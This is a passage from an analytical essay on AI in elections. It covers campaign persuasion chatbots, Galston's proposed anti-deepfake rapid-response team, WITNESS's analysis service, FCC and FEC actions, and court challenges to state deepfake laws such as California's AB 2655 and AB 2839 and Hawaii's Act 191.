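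KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* gives a similar figure from Wisconsin's Supreme Court race. A group supporting Chris Taylor hired Convos to text more than a million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations. Even if 4 in every 100 conversations had won Taylor a vote, a generous assumption given the experimental results, the effort would have produced about 400 votes in a race she won by a large margin. Some people who replied probably supported her already. An openly partisan bot may also be less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find AI less convincing when they think it is biased.

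These numbers could grow if people get used to discussing politics with chatbots. For now, the main limit is getting people's attention, as it was for the forgeries of 2024.

### Slower dangers

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that attention should move from the 2024 elections to longer-term risks. They fear that using AI to replace political communication could erode representative democracy. They also think AI could concentrate wealth and power until only the appearance of democracy remains. They add that economic trends in media and technology could further weaken sources of trustworthy information.

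The texting bots are an early and limited example of the first risk. A campaign may learn more about voters' concerns from thousands of bot conversations than from a few town-hall meetings, but the candidate takes no part in those conversations. The second risk is plausible because the best models are very persuasive and the companies that control them could decide which positions they will argue for. The third is relevant to Galston's fear about trust, since a voter who doubts a recording needs a reliable news organisation to check it. All three are predictions, and small effects in the 2024 elections are not much evidence against them. Testing them would take many years of tracking who owns the models, how often representatives deal with voters in person and whether local newsrooms survive.

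## Safeguards: what Galston proposed and what was tried

Galston's remedy was a nonpartisan "anti-deepfake SWAT team" of the best researchers from universities and industry. In the report that Brookings published, the plan takes up a single paragraph, but a fairly specific one:

- The team would run a hotline day and night.
- Candidates for elected office could send it suspected deepfakes, and it would rule on each within 24 hours.
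- It would have a named contact at as many news outlets and platforms as possible, across the political spectrum.
- Outlets would sign a pledge to label every recording the team judged to be a deepfake as false and misleading. Platforms would also remove it.

None of this needed a new law. The other efforts Galston described were slower or more general. They might eventually have improved detection, but they gave a campaign no one to contact when a fake appeared on a Friday night. The Senate had passed a bill requiring an annual report on forgery technology, DARPA was paying for software that looks for errors such as mismatched earrings, and Facebook had announced a $10 million detection contest.

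Election officials had no role in the plan. No proposal by Galston from 2023 or later, for officials or anyone else, is known.

### One recording, step by step

Suppose on the Thursday evening before a Tuesday election, an anonymous account posts a 40-second audio clip of a Senate candidate promising a contract to a donor. The candidate's staff call the hotline and send the clip. The researchers run detection software, compare the voice with genuine speeches and look for older recordings that someone might have cut up. By Friday evening they rule that the clip is a deepfake and tell their contacts. Newspapers and broadcasters that signed the pledge label it false, platforms take it down, and the candidate still has the weekend to campaign.

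The researchers may not reach a verdict, though. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has run a similar service since March 2023, reported that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed. The reasons included heavy compression and a lack of suitable training data. Human experts may do better than the tools, and people presumably send WITNESS the harder cases. But Galston's pledge has no category for "probably fake". The team will eventually discredit a genuine clip if it labels doubtful ones as fake, but if it stays silent about a doubtful clip, the candidate's opponents can present the silence as proof that the clip is real.

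The time a ruling takes is a problem mainly at the end of a campaign. The fake Slovak recording surfaced two days before the vote, so a 24-hour ruling would have come just in time. A ruling on a clip released on the eve of an election might not come until the polls had closed. No pledge by news outlets and platforms would stop people from passing a clip around by private message or chain email.

Galston acknowledged that the plan would need both major parties and their candidates to take part. If one party refused, its candidates could call every ruling partisan, and the outlets its voters trust would have little reason to sign. The label would then be missing from the outlets whose audiences were most ready to believe the clip.

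A bigger gap is that Galston's pledge covers only recordings that the team judges to be deepfakes, even though he thought false denials of real recordings were worse than fakes. A candidate lying about a real recording would not send it in. A rival could, but even if the team announced that it had found no sign of forgery, the pledge would not require any outlet to report this.

### Rapid analysis services and the 2024 accord

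WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force is probably the closest match for Galston's team. In its pilot, about 40 research and commercial experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The project's manager, Shirin Anlen, told GIJN that audio fakes appeared to be the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) lists eight countries where the Force has helped people respond to deceptive AI during elections, including Ghana, Georgia and the United States.

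WITNESS found that about a third of the cases the Force analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-made. This supports Galston's worry about denials, although the labels didn't necessarily come from politicians protecting themselves, and the figure covers only cases that reached the Force. It also suggests that a team like Galston's would spend much of its time on real recordings.

In *Year of elections*, Raina (2024) described the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which she headed during India's 2024 election. The unit took suspect clips from the public, while Galston's hotline was for candidates. In the United States, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered free detection software during the 2024 campaign and closed in January 2025.

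News outlets and platforms do not have to act on these services' findings. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to work on detection and provenance labels and to respond to deceptive content on their services, but they did not commit to removing every deepfake or to following the rulings of independent experts, which was the central idea of Galston's plan.

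Capacity would also be a problem. The pilot handled dozens of clips, and guaranteeing every candidate in an American general election an answer within 24 hours would require far more capacity.

### Galston on legislation

Galston mostly followed Chesney and Citron on the law. He reported their view that an outright ban on deepfakes would probably be unconstitutional, and that existing civil law, such as copyright and defamation, would be of limited use.

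Galston was more hopeful about amending Section 230. Chesney and Citron had persuaded him that courts had turned it into near-blanket immunity, even for a company that knowingly distributed illegal content. They wanted to protect only companies that took "reasonable steps to address unlawful uses" of their services. Congress had recently held platforms responsible for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking, so there was a precedent.

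A duty to address "unlawful" uses would not cover the many misleading fakes that break no law, though a fake that defames a candidate may already be illegal. Galston reported Chesney and Citron's admission that criminal law did more for victims of stalking, intimidation and incitement than for the political process. Changing Section 230 would therefore do little about lawful fakes unless legislators also outlawed them, which raises the constitutional problem again.

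Galston was doubtful about compulsory labels too. In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill to make it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake without a digital marker and a written statement. Galston repeated critics' concern that the bill would cover satire and entertainment, and added that honest creators would be more likely to comply than people trying to swing an election. He thought the bill had poor prospects.

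He also warned platforms that if they did nothing and deepfakes spread through the 2020 election, Congress might remove their legal immunity and courts might reinterpret the First Amendment. By late 2026, courts were using that immunity and the First Amendment to strike down state laws.

### Federal agencies

Galston wrote that the FCC, the Federal Election Commission and the Federal Trade Commission could do little under existing law, but the FCC turned out to have more power than he expected. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 US Elections* reports that in February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, the agency ruled unanimously that a 30-year-old law already made robocalls using cloned voices illegal. No known decision has since reversed this. The ruling applies only to telephone calls, so it would not have covered the Slovak recording.

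The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges. The case was unusually favourable to investigators because they could trace the calls and identify the person responsible, which would have been harder with an anonymous Telegram account.

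In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule for AI in campaign advertising. It said its existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate or party applied regardless of the technology used. That ban is much narrower than a general rule against deceptive deepfakes. As of June 2026, no federal law regulated AI imitations in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

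### State laws and the courts

States moved much faster. After the 2024 vote, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 states with laws on AI in election communications, 18 of which relied on disclosure. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), and 28 of them required disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some election deepfakes even when they carried a warning. In many states that require disclosure, a campaign can keep showing a fabricated confession as long as it adds the required label.

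The count does not show how many of these laws a state could enforce. The main laws and rulings were these:

| Law | What it does | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates within 72 hours of a report | Federal judge struck it down in August 2025; California appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Bars people from knowingly distributing deceptive election content, mainly in the 120 days before a vote | Same judge struck it down in August 2025 |
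| California AB 2355 | Makes political committees label AI-made ads | Not part of these rulings |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bars deceptive election deepfakes unless they carry a prominent disclaimer | Federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | Restricts campaign ads that use AI to misrepresent a candidate | Federal judge blocked enforcement against two plaintiffs in September 2026 |

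California lost twice, on different grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez first ruled against AB 2655, which sought to make platforms remove deepfakes. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that he found the law was overridden by Section 230, the source of the immunity Galston wanted Congress to narrow. Both sides had filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit appeals court by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by lawyers for one of the challengers. No decision on the appeal is known.

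Even if California wins, its 72-hour deadline is long for the last days of a campaign, and the 24-hour ruling Galston proposed would suit them better. Pew Research Center noted that the 72 hours ran from when someone reported a post, so a platform could have left the Slovak recording up until after the election and still complied.

AB 2839 failed on free-speech grounds. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned the fake Biden call. But the law penalised fakes that might harm a candidate while allowing flattering ones, and it let almost anyone who received a fake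 sue over it. He also thought the required disclaimer would "kill the joke" in a parody, since in many videos it would fill the screen.

The Hawaii decision matters more for other states that require disclaimers, because Hawaii's Act 191 allowed any deepfake with a suitable one. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park found that the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether their work created a risk of harming a candidate's prospects. The law required a video's disclaimer to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text shown, so a law with a smaller label and a clearer standard might fare better in court.

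Such a law can reach material that few people would call a convincing forgery. In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates on flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that the judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order cleared the way for the committee's general-election ads.

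### The free-speech objection

The challengers see these laws as censorship of political speech. Christopher Kohls made a video that mocked Kamala Harris with an AI imitation of her voice, and labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and later signed the California laws. Kohls, the satirical site the Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble told the appeals court that AB 2655 imposed "paternalistic, selective limitations on speech" and that California had not proved that the content the law targeted had "ever deceived a single voter". The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which supported them, argued that people could answer false speech with more speech, and that courts should not make government "the arbiter of truth".

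California replied that AB 2839 covered only media that would falsely look authentic to a reasonable person. Its expert said deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for a government to counter them. Hawaii's expert made a similar argument, and the challengers' expert in that case answered that written falsehoods also stick and spread quickly.

In the AB 2839 case, Mendez found that ordinary people had taken some of the challengers' own videos for real, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no voter was ever deceived. But people can be fooled by a video without changing their vote because of it. Because the state has to justify the restriction, the shortage of measurable effects in 2024 helps the challengers in court.

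Their case for counter-speech is strongest when a fake appears weeks before a vote and journalists have time to investigate. It is much weaker in the final hours, and in Slovakia the pre-election silence made it weaker still. But California's law was not confined to those hours, and Mendez suggested several narrower versions. One would cover only provable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. Another would allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue, as in defamation law.

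Galston's plan largely avoids the constitutional objection because the outlets would join voluntarily. It is also close to what the judges recommended. In Hawaii, the challengers suggested a government committee to track and flag deceptive media, and Mendez wrote that California could form committees to combat false election content. A government committee would have more trouble persuading the other party that it was neutral, so Galston's choice of outside experts still makes sense.

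The judges also pointed to existing remedies such as defamation, but Galston was less hopeful about these. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported that some candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads and that Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin had received a legal demand. A demand letter can arrive within a day, but a lawsuit is unlikely to end before the election, and damages afterwards would not recover lost votes.

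Election officials are better placed to correct lies about when and where to vote, because they have the official information. NCSL described how the federal cybersecurity agency CISA worked with the FBI and with state and local officials to detect problems and educate the public. The federal government had withdrawn much of its support by the 2026 midterms, so more of this work fell to the states.

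### Evidence that safeguards reduced harm

There is little evidence on whether these safeguards work. Kuckuk (2025), who works for NCSL, told Vermont legislators that research had not clearly shown that disclosure labels, the most common safeguard, are effective. Their effects were small and depended on the wording, and a label might hurt the campaign that used it. If so, the rules hurt honest campaigns that comply, while anonymous forgers ignore them, much as Galston expected.

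Education has somewhat better support. In the Hawaii case, experts on both sides agreed that people with stronger media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes and less likely to believe them. The state's expert objected mainly that teaching these skills would cost more than a ban. The challengers' expert also cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced engagement with misinformation and slowed its spread. Neither finding shows an effect on votes.

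No known study compares the harm that occurred with what would have happened without the FCC ruling or the technology accord. The fine may well deter other political consultants. WITNESS's figures cover what the Force examined, but not whether anyone changed their mind after hearing its conclusions.

Researchers could test Galston's idea fairly cheaply by showing one group a deepfake alone and another group the same clip with a ruling from independent experts. They could then repeat the test with a real recording that a politician had falsely denied, to see whether such rulings reduce the liar's dividend. Comparing states before and after they passed their laws would be harder because, judging by the 2024 counts, most states would probably have too few deceptive fakes to compare.
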